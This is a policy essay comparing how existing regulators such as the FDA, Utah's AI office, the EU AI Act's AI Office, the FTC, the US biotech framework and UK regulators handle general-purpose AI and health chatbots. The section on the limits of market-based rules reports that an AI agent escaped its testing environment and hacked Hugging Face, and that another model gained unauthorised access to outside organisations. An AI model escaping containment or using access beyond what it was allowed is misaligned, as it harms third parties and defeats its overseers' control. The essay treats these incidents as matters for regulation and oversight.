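The FDA has not treated general chatbots as devices. In January 2026 Marty Makary, then its commissioner, said that companies could offer software without FDA regulation if it simply provides information. A review published that year, *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, points out that general-purpose models carry warnings against clinical use, yet the public increasingly relies on them for health decisions. According to the review, existing models would probably fail the standards for devices.

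The FDA can look beyond a disclaimer, because its rules let officials infer intended use from a product's design and distribution. But since 2021, a company's knowledge that clinicians use its device in an unapproved way has not been enough to show that the company intends that use. This limit applies to devices already on the market, but a chatbot developer would make the same argument.

Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that ChatGPT Health is a medical device because its intended use includes diagnosing people from their symptoms and referring them to care, and they want the FDA to intervene. OpenAI says the product is not for diagnosis or treatment. Martin and Peile's argument is much stronger against ChatGPT Health than against ordinary ChatGPT, because building a separate product around medical records shows some medical purpose. OpenAI could reply that Congress removed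 record-keeping and general wellness from device law in 2016, and a court would have to decide how much of the product fits those exclusions.

The same difficulty arises with chatbots that people use as therapists. In November 2025 the FDA asked its outside advisers on digital health how it should review a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with depression. They also considered harder versions, such as one for children. The discussion was useful to companies that want to sell a treatment, but it did not cover people who confide in an ordinary chatbot. In *If a therapy bot walks like a duck*, Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues (2025) cite documented harms, including suicides, and argue that device law should regulate such chatbots by what they do.

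The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on devices that use generative AI proposes to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Software that explains a leaflet to a patient would rank low on both scales, while a system that orders drugs would rank high on both. The agency received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include model developers, supports this way of judging risk in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but also asks the FDA to leave out tools that do not meet the legal definition of a device. The two scales do not help decide whether a general chatbot meets that definition.

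This part of the record weakens the case for relying on sectoral regulators. FDA staff could judge a model's answer about a stroke better than any AI agency could, but the law gives them no occasion to do so until a company makes a medical claim. The rule also gives companies a poor incentive, because a developer can stay outside regulation by saying nothing but moves closer to it by testing its model on stroke questions and advertising the results.

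### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah has instead treated medical AI a little like a junior doctor. Federal law lets only a licensed practitioner prescribe drugs, but the states decide whom to license. Since 2024 Utah has had an AI office that can temporarily relax state rules for a company.

In October 2026 Utah let Nolla Health use AI to write first prescriptions for acne. The pilot lasts a year and covers only topical treatments, according to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026). *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes how supervision loosens in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact until the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah approved two other pilots at about the same time, for prescription refills and for care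 plans in pelvic floor therapy, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026).

The stages should reveal common mistakes, such as prescribing for a rash that is not acne, but they will probably miss rare ones. If the AI made a dangerous error with one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing no such error among the first 500 would be about 60 percent. That risk may be acceptable for acne cream, but it would not be for drugs that can kill.

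Utah's experiment supports the case for using existing authorities. A state office used a power it already had, started with a small risk and set terms that a doctor can check. It could do this because Nolla applied with one use and a short list of treatments. The scheme gives Utah no authority over a general chatbot whose developer never applies.

The state also cannot waive federal device law. Legal experts quoted in Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* doubt that the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, and warn that regulators could confuse their roles. A bill introduced in the House in 2025 would let an AI system count as a prescriber only if the state had authorised it and the FDA had cleared or approved it. The bill would settle who answers for a prescribing system, but again only if somebody offers it as one.

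### A product safety law meets a product for anything

The European Union's AI Act began as a product safety law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021 and modelled it on the rules behind the CE mark on toys, lifts and machinery. Under those rules, a maker checks a product against legal requirements before selling it, sometimes with an outside body, and national authorities then monitor the market. The proposal banned a few uses of AI and put the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These were safety components of products the EU already regulated, such as medical devices, and systems for listed purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams.

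All of this depended on a system's "intended purpose", which the proposal defined by the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. A company had to show that its system was accurate enough for that purpose. A language model that people could use for anything had no such purpose, so nothing in the proposal clearly applied to its developer.

The duties would have fallen on whoever gave the model a purpose. If a small recruitment firm had built a tool for ranking job applicants on top of another company's language model, the firm would have become the provider of a high-risk system and had to document the quality of its training data. Only the model's developer would have had that data, and the proposal did not clearly require the developer to share it.

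EU governments first leaned towards leaving general-purpose systems out of the AI Act. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency of the Council, where the governments negotiate, drafted a provision that selling such a system would not by itself bring it under the Act. A year later the governments agreed to extend some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems, with details to follow. After ChatGPT became popular, the European Parliament voted in June 2023 for separate duties on the developers of what it called foundation models. France, Germany and Italy objected that November and proposed codes of conduct instead. The negotiators settled on binding rules in December 2023, and the Act came into force in August 2024.

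### The chapter on general-purpose models

The new chapter regulates the model itself, whatever anyone uses it for. The Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to do a wide range of distinct tasks competently. This ability is hard to measure, so the Commission's guidelines use training computation as a guide. The threshold is 10²³ operations for a model that can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

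Every provider must document its model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The recruitment firm would now have a right to information from the developer.

The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the first threshold. Anthropic later chose the same number for its proposed American framework. A provider can argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size, and the Commission can designate smaller models that it thinks are dangerous. Providers of these models must test them, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of control among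 the risks. EU law therefore makes the developer partly responsible when a person at home asks for a poison recipe, even though no sector's regulator supervises that person.

The chapter sets no standard for whether the model's answer about a stroke is good enough. The EU's medical device law and the high-risk rules apply if a company sells the model as a diagnostic tool, but mostly do not apply when people ask a general chatbot. EU rules now cover catastrophic risks from these models but leave much of the ordinary medical risk uncovered.

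### What Brussels has enforced and postponed

The duties on model providers began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026, more than five years after the original proposal. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission's AI Office can demand documents, examine models, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

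The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

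The parts of the Act that rely on national and sectoral authorities are running late. An amending law known as the AI Omnibus moved the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for systems with listed purposes, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that lawmakers rushed it through so that the delay would take effect before the old deadline. It did so six days before. National governments were also slow to prepare. Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, a step due in August 2025.

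This is some of the best evidence for a central body. Legislators started with a framework built for objects with specific purposes, found that it did not work for general-purpose models, and had to write rules for the models. The small central office then started work on time, while the dispersed system fell behind schedule. The comparison is slightly unfair to the dispersed system, because the high-risk rules cover far more companies and depend on detailed technical standards that were not ready. Five years is also a long wait, which supports Corrigan and Daniels's point that existing powers are faster when they fit.

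### The limits of a rule tied to the market

The first hard case concerned models with no customers. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

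Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which relies on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

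Some lawyers think the Act does not cover these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exception. But the Act requires providers of the most capable models to deal with risks that arise from development, and the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission's guidelines, which do not bind courts, treat everything a company develops from one large training run as a single model. On that view, the Act would cover a test version of a model already on sale.

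The Commission has the better argument if the escaped agent came from the same training run as a product on sale, and a weak one if it did not. The legislators had removed intended purpose from the chapter but kept the rule from product safety law that duties begin when somebody puts a product on the market. Toys rarely hurt strangers before they go on sale, but an AI agent can, so a law for general-purpose models also has to cover models still in the laboratory.

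### A regulator of conduct

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) does not need to know what kind of product a model is, because its statute forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, whatever the company sells. If a general chatbot tells a user with chest pain that the cause is only indigestion, and the user has a heart attack, the FTC could examine whether the company acted unfairly or deceptively.

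| Law | What brings a product under it | Does it cover this chatbot? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US device law | The maker's intended use | Probably not, if the maker sells it for general use |
| Utah's pilot scheme | An agreement on one use | No |
| EU high-risk rules | An intended purpose on the Act's lists | Probably not |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Wide abilities | Yes, but they set no standard for medical answers |
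| US ban on unfair or deceptive practices | The company's conduct | Yes, if the conduct was deceptive or unfair |

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations that it had begun that summer (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The demands ran to 50 pages for each company and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On October 26 the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that people at other AI companies also received such demands, though the agency would not name them.

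This speed supports the case for relying on existing agencies. The FTC could ask about the escaped agents without Congress passing an AI law or a court deciding whether a model was a device, an export or an information service. Meanwhile, European lawyers were still debating whether the AI Act covered the agents.

The FTC will find it harder to win a case than to open one. Under its deception test, a company must have made a claim or omitted something in a way that would probably mislead a reasonable customer about something important. The FTC would have a good case if a developer advertised that its agents could not leave their test environment and its engineers knew otherwise. A developer that promises little is much safer. The deception test therefore has some of the same weakness as the intended-use rule, since a prominent warning against medical use helps a company under both.

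The FTC can find a practice unfair regardless of what the company said about it. The agency must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Hugging Face could hardly have avoided the break-in, but it is a business and was not OpenAI's customer in this matter, so the agency would have to explain how consumers were harmed. The last condition makes it harder to bring a case against releasing a popular general-purpose model, because the benefits to every user count against the harm done by a few. The agency would do better to challenge a specific failure, such as running a hacking test on a computer connected to the open internet.

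The FTC has already reversed its position on tools with many uses. In 2024 it acted against Rytr, an AI writing service, because one feature could produce detailed customer reviews with no basis in what the user had entered. The commission's two Republicans dissented, arguing that the feature also had honest uses. In December 2025, with Republicans in control, the FTC set aside the order against Rytr and found that the complaint had not shown a violation. Anyone who argues that the maker of a general tool is responsible for its possible misuse would now have to overcome that decision.

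The FTC's remedies are also limited. It generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of the ban on unfair or deceptive practices, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main way of getting refunds through the courts. It can order a company to change its behaviour, but the order must be specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an order that required LabMD, a medical laboratory, to adopt a reasonable data security programme, because the order did not specify what the company had to stop doing. An order to make a model reasonably safe would face the same objection.

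Anthropic told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. These may come through a settlement, in which a company accepts terms that a court might not impose, but a settlement binds only the company that signs it. The FTC could write a general rule for testing AI agents, though since 1975 Congress has required it to take extra steps, including informal hearings, before adopting a rule against an unfair practice.

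## What happens when existing regulators are told to share a technology? Biotechnology and UK AI policy

The FDA, the FCC and the FTC each began regulating AI separately, under existing law. In two other cases, a government decided in advance to divide responsibility for a new technology among existing regulators. The United States did this for genetic engineering in 1986, and Britain did it for AI in 2023. The American arrangement is now forty years old, old enough to show which gaps the agencies closed and how much time that took.

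### Dividing genetic engineering by use

By the early 1980s companies and universities wanted to release genetically engineered microbes and plants outdoors, but no federal statute had been written specifically for such organisms. In 1984 the Reagan administration formed a working group to decide whether existing laws were adequate, and the group concluded that they mostly were. According to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986), existing laws could protect the public and give companies certainty sooner than new legislation could. Corrigan and Daniels later made the same argument about speed for AI. A single statute also looked impractical because the products would include foods, drugs and pesticides, which different agencies already regulated.

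The Framework therefore assigned most products to an agency by their use. The FDA regulated foods and drugs, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulated microbial pesticides and most other engineered microbes, and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) regulated plants through its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). If two agencies had jurisdiction over a product, one led the review. Officials from the agencies also sat on a coordinating committee that drafted common definitions and shared scientific information but could not approve or refuse products.

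People usually summarise this policy as regulating the product, not the process. It rested on the assumption that genetic engineering itself posed no special risks, according to the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology's *Guide to U.S. Regulation of Genetically Modified Food and Agricultural Biotechnology Products*. On that view, an engineered tomato should be subject to the same food safety law as any other tomato.

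Fogleman (1987), an early critic, objected in *Regulating Science* that Congress had designed these laws for finished products, not research. The main rules for laboratories were guidelines from the National Institutes of Health, which bound only institutions that took the agency's money. The EU's AI Act has a similar difficulty with AI agents still in testing.

### Plants as pests, salmon as drugs

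No existing statute mentioned genetic engineering, so each agency needed a term in an old law that it could stretch to cover the new product.

| Product | Legal hook | Agency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crop made with material from a plant pest | Possible plant pest | USDA |
| Crop that makes its own insecticide | Contains a pesticide | EPA |
| Industrial microbe combining genes from different genera | New chemical substance | EPA |
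| Fast-growing salmon | The added DNA is a new animal drug | FDA |
| Mosquito that shrinks the wild population | Animal drug, then pesticide from 2017 | FDA, then EPA |

The legal basis for regulating engineered plants worked well at first. A plant pest is an organism that can injure or cause disease in plants, and from 1987 APHIS required a permit for an engineered plant if its developer had used a plant pest to make it. The rule covered nearly every engineered crop, because the standard method relied on a soil bacterium that naturally inserts its own DNA into plants and gives them tumours. But it depended entirely on how the developer had made the plant, which the Framework was supposed to disregard.

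Developers could escape the rule by changing their method. In 2011 the lawn care company Scotts asked USDA about a Kentucky bluegrass it had engineered to survive the weedkiller glyphosate. Scotts had fired the new genes into the grass cells on tiny metal particles and used no DNA from a plant pest, so USDA replied that its engineered-plant rules did not apply. If Scotts had used the bacterium to make the same grass, it would have needed a permit to plant it outdoors.

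The FDA's legal basis for regulating genetically engineered animals was broader but suited them less well. In 2009 the agency explained that it would treat DNA inserted into an animal as a new animal drug, because the DNA was intended to change how the animal's body worked. In 2015 it approved the first food animal under this review, a salmon that reaches market size in about half the usual time, roughly twenty years after the company first approached the agency. A federal judge upheld the FDA's reading of "drug" in 2019, but the next year he found that the agency had not properly considered what would happen if the salmon escaped and established themselves in the wild. Drug reviewers could judge whether the fish was healthy and safe to eat, but had more trouble assessing ecological risks.

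### The mosquito that changed agencies

The British company Oxitec engineered male mosquitoes with a gene that kills their offspring young. Releasing enough of them should reduce the population of a species that spreads dengue and Zika, without adding to the number of bites, since males do not bite. The FDA took the case under its animal drug rules. This was awkward because an animal drug normally has to be safe for the animal that receives it, and this one was meant to kill mosquitoes.

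In August 2016, during the Zika epidemic, the FDA finished an environmental review that would have allowed a trial of Oxitec's mosquitoes in Florida, but the trial did not happen under the FDA. In October 2017 the agency announced that the EPA would regulate mosquito products meant to reduce the mosquito population, as pesticides, while the FDA would keep those meant to prevent disease in people or animals. The EPA issued a permit in 2020, and Oxitec released its first mosquitoes in the Florida Keys in April 2021, about a decade after it had begun planning a trial there.

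The agencies settled the boundary themselves without a new statute, which counts in favour of the sectoral approach. The White House had also pushed them, ordering the FDA, the EPA and USDA in July 2015 to update the Framework and commission an expert analysis of future products, according to the National Science and Technology Council's request for information. The FDA published its first draft of the mosquito policy in January 2017, the same month the White House issued the updated Framework.

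### Twenty years on one rule

USDA's trouble with plants lasted longer, even though Congress had supplied a remedy in 2000, when it broadened the department's power over noxious weeds to include any plant that can harm crops, livestock, public health or the environment. USDA could have used this power on an engineered grass that spread out of control, whatever method its developer had used. The department's existing weed rules were a poor substitute because they list whole species or other botanical groups, so they cover an engineered plant only if its ordinary relatives are also listed.

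The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024) describes what USDA did next. In 2004 USDA announced that it might add noxious weeds to its rules on engineered plants, and in 2005 its auditors urged it to finish. It published a proposal in 2008, received more than 88,000 comments and withdrew the proposal in 2015. That year the auditors found that USDA had still not carried out three of their 28 recommendations from 2005, including the one on weeds.

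USDA tried again in January 2017. It warned that under the old rules some harmful plants "may entirely escape regulation" if their developers avoided using plant pests. The new proposal drew only 203 comments, but the department withdrew it within ten months, citing concerns about innovation. Its final rule, in 2020, left out noxious weeds and exempted engineered plants that conventional breeding could have produced.

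Farm and environmental groups sued, and on December 2, 2024 the court threw out the rule. Applying *Loper Bright*, the judge agreed with USDA that the law left it free to choose whether to use its power to regulate weeds. USDA lost because it had not explained why it was ignoring problems it had described at length three years earlier. It had also justified the breeding exemption with a 1989 study's assumption that the risks of conventional breeding were manageable, without addressing a 2002 study in its own files that rejected this assumption.

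Unlike the FCC in the broadband case, USDA had the power it needed and twenty years to use it. APHIS returned to its pre-2020 rules, including the "Am I Regulated" process, through which developers ask whether a plant falls under those rules. APHIS (2024) announced that permits it had already issued remained valid. A 1987 regulatory trigger based on a particular laboratory technique is therefore in force again.

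An engineered American chestnut shows how one product can fall under three agencies. The tree carries a wheat gene that helps it survive the blight that destroyed the species in the wild a century ago. Its developers, at a public university in New York, went to USDA because they had used the bacterium to engineer it, to the EPA because the tree makes a substance that protects it from a fungus, and to the FDA because people eat chestnuts. USDA released the tree from its rules on August 28, 2026 (Bergeson, 2026, *USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Genetically Engineered for Enhanced Blight Tolerance*), about six years after the developers petitioned. Some of the delay was their own fault, since they discovered in 2023 that they had been testing a different line from the one they had described.

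### Escapes, recalls and safety

The worst failures came where one agency's decision depended on another agency's enforcement. In 1998 the EPA approved StarLink, a corn that makes its own insecticide, for animal feed but not for people, because the protein might cause allergies. Farmers and grain elevators did not keep it separate from other corn. In 2000 it turned up in taco shells, and food companies recalled hundreds of products. Government scientists tested people who reported reactions and found no evidence that StarLink had caused them. The EPA's condition made sense scientifically, but nobody was checking whether StarLink had entered the grain supply for human food.

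In 2006 traces of an unapproved engineered rice appeared in the American harvest, and some foreign markets shut out American exporters. Bayer, which owned the rice, later agreed to pay farmers up to $750 million. Congress's investigators counted six such releases by 2008. They found no evidence that any had harmed human or animal health, but also found that the three agencies had no coordinated programme for monitoring engineered crops once they were on sale. Congress told USDA in 2008 to improve its record keeping and its response to unauthorised releases. In the 2020 rule, USDA made developers keep records for two years instead of one but required no new kinds of record.

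The safety record is good all the same. In 2016 a National Academies committee reviewed the research on engineered crops and found no substantiated evidence that foods made from them were riskier than other foods. This is the strongest point in favour of the Framework. It is hard to say how much credit the agencies deserve, because the first products were mostly familiar crops with one or two added traits, and food companies had their own reasons to avoid a scandal. In 2017 another Academies committee warned that the number and variety of new products could overwhelm the agencies.

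Genetic engineering is also easier to divide among regulators than general-purpose AI, because it reaches the public as a seed, a fish or a medicine, each with a seller and a use. With a chatbot, people use the general-purpose technology directly.

### Britain asks its regulators

The British government's March 2023 white paper on AI regulation proposed no new law or regulator. Existing regulators would apply five principles in their own fields, which Local Government Lawyer's *Equalities watchdog expresses concern at its limited ability to respond to risks* lists as safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Neither the principles nor the expectation that regulators would work together had legal force, as Deloitte's *The UK’s framework for AI regulation* explains. The government thought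 it might later have to oblige regulators to take the principles into account. It also planned a central function to review whether the regulators' powers and remits were adequate, so on paper the plan was a version of the hub-and-spoke model.

In February 2024 ministers asked the main regulators how they were putting the white paper into practice. Each had until April 30 to describe the AI risks in its field, what it was doing about them, and how its capability compared with what it needed. The government published the replies on May 1 as *Regulators’ strategic approaches to AI* (2024). This was useful because it made regulators state publicly what they lacked, which for some was a great deal. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), Britain's counterpart to the FDA for drugs and devices, reported about three full-time staff working on its uses of AI, according to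 the trade association techUK.

The government offered regulators a £10 million fund to help them build AI capability. The fund paid for separate projects and did not raise any regulator's core budget. Computer Weekly counts at least 13 regulators with responsibilities for AI, so an even split would have given each about £770,000. The government had also put £100 million into the AI Safety Institute, a new central body for testing advanced models, according to its *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told IAPP that the approach was "all eyes, no hands" because the regulators' funding and powers were insufficient. That May, a House of Commons committee also judged the £10 million clearly insufficient.

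### Sixty experts at one regulator, three at another

Two years later the regulators were still very unevenly equipped. In February 2026 three of them gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026): Ofcom, which regulates communications; the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law; and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC).

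| Body | What it covers | Staff or money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Security Institute (the renamed AI Safety Institute) | Testing the most advanced models | More than 100 technical specialists, October 2026 |
| Ofcom | Broadcasting, telecoms, post, online safety | About 100 technology experts and about 60 in AI and machine learning, February 2026 |
| MHRA | Medicines and medical devices | About three full-time staff on its uses of AI, 2024 |
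| EHRC | Equality and human rights law | Total budget of £17.1 million, frozen from 2012 to 2026 |

Ofcom shows that a sectoral regulator with money can hire for AI. The EHRC is at the other extreme. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told the committee that £17.1 million had been the minimum for its legal duties in 2012, and that the freeze amounted to a 35 percent cut over ten years. The government had promised to discuss regulators' future needs with them before the last spending review, but she said nobody had done so with the EHRC.

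These gaps matter because oversight of a single AI system can depend on the weakest regulator involved. If a hospital buys a diagnostic tool that works badly for black patients, the MHRA and the EHRC both have a reason to investigate, but neither has many staff to do it. The OPCW can hire the data scientists its advisers want from one budget, whereas Britain has at least 13 budgets to adjust.

### What the regulators could and could not reach

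Existing law covered a good deal. The EHRC supported an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because facial recognition software failed to recognise him. Stephenson said that the technology was worse at recognising black faces, and that the driver could not have afforded to bring the case alone. The Equality Act 2010 needed no amendment for this. Ofcom was investigating X over its chatbot, Grok, partly over whether the company had properly taken people's privacy into account. Parliament had also just given the ICO new powers to compel witnesses and require technical reports on a system, the kind of targeted addition that Corrigan and Daniels recommend for American agencies.

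The regulators also described the limits of their powers. The Online Safety Act applies to services where users share material with one another, to search engines and to pornography sites, and Ofcom's Andrew Breeze said that some chatbots and image generators did not fit squarely into any of these categories. William Malcolm of the ICO said that data protection law had coped well with new technology, but he acknowledged open questions about general-purpose models. For example, people have a right to have their personal data deleted, but a developer cannot simply delete one person's data from a trained model. His office also has no power over a model's dangers when no personal data is involved.

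Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, compared AI with medicines and asked whether any of the three could refuse a new AI product before release, and none could. Breeze replied that the answer depended on whether AI was more like electricity, which governments leave to regulators in each sector, or more like a drug. Stephenson wanted the government to fund existing regulators properly before anything else. Both positions are reasonable, but regulators also have a stake in the outcome, since a new body might take over some of their work.

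Some of the harm occurs where there is hardly a regulator. Stephenson gave the example of the tax authority, which had used AI to look for parents claiming child benefit after leaving the country. She said that in 63 percent of the cases the parents had not left for good. Some had flown out and come back by land through Ireland, so the travel data missed their return. A legal review for the Ada Lovelace Institute had found in 2023 that many areas, including recruitment and parts of the government's own work, had no strong regulator to apply the principles.

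### The bill that never came

In July 2024 the government promised legislation that would put requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. It had still not introduced a bill by October 2026, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). A witness told the human rights committee in October 2025 that officials had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", according to evidence published by the UK Parliament.

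The Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on September 14, 2026. The committee called the law "patchy and confused" and found that no single body coordinated the regulation of AI, although the government had announced a steering committee to do so in 2024. It criticised large developers for passing liability on to the smaller organisations that use their systems. It recommended an AI bill with a new regulator, prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights, and a ban on systems powerful enough to escape human control.

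The government had two months to reply. The deadline passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. The government's public position has shifted slightly. In September a spokesperson said that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient", as quoted in Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). In July a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the technology department and gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at cabinet meetings (Stanciuc, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*, 2026). The department had been responsible for coordinating the regulators.

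### Centre or sectors?

In American biotechnology, the agencies did nearly all the work, including writing rules, reviewing products and handling recalls. The centre was most useful when it decided which agency was responsible for what, in 1986 and again around the time oversight of the mosquitoes moved to the EPA. Neither the centre nor, in practice, USDA's own auditors could make the department finish a rule. In 2008 Congress told USDA to act, but asked only for whatever new regulations the secretary "considers appropriate". USDA's twenty-year delay supports Hundt's case for writing deadlines into a statute.

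Britain's centre has done much more, and most of it concerns AI models that no sectoral regulator was examining. Its AI Security Institute has tested the safeguards of leading models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, before their release. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, an October statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) reported that a separate government cyber unit had used advanced AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments, and announced that the government was starting to plan how it would respond if AI agents caused serious harm. Neither Ofcom nor the MHRA could easily have done this work. But the centre was much less successful at strengthening the regulators, which was its original purpose under the white paper.

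The institute also has no legal powers. On November 18 another group of MPs, in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), praised its work and listed ten gaps in Britain's safeguards for the most capable AI. The government has no statutory right to examine a model and no power to halt its release, and developers have no duty to report incidents. The institute has expertise, but if it found a dangerous fault that a developer refused to fix, it would have to rely on persuasion. USDA, by contrast, had the power to close its gap but did not use it for two decades.

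The arrangement depends on the goodwill of AI companies, most of them based in the United States, and of the US government. In his October statement, Narayan told Parliament that ministers had spent the previous few weeks working with the developers and with Washington to preserve the institute's access to the most powerful models before release. They succeeded, and by the time of the statement the institute's scientists were testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.
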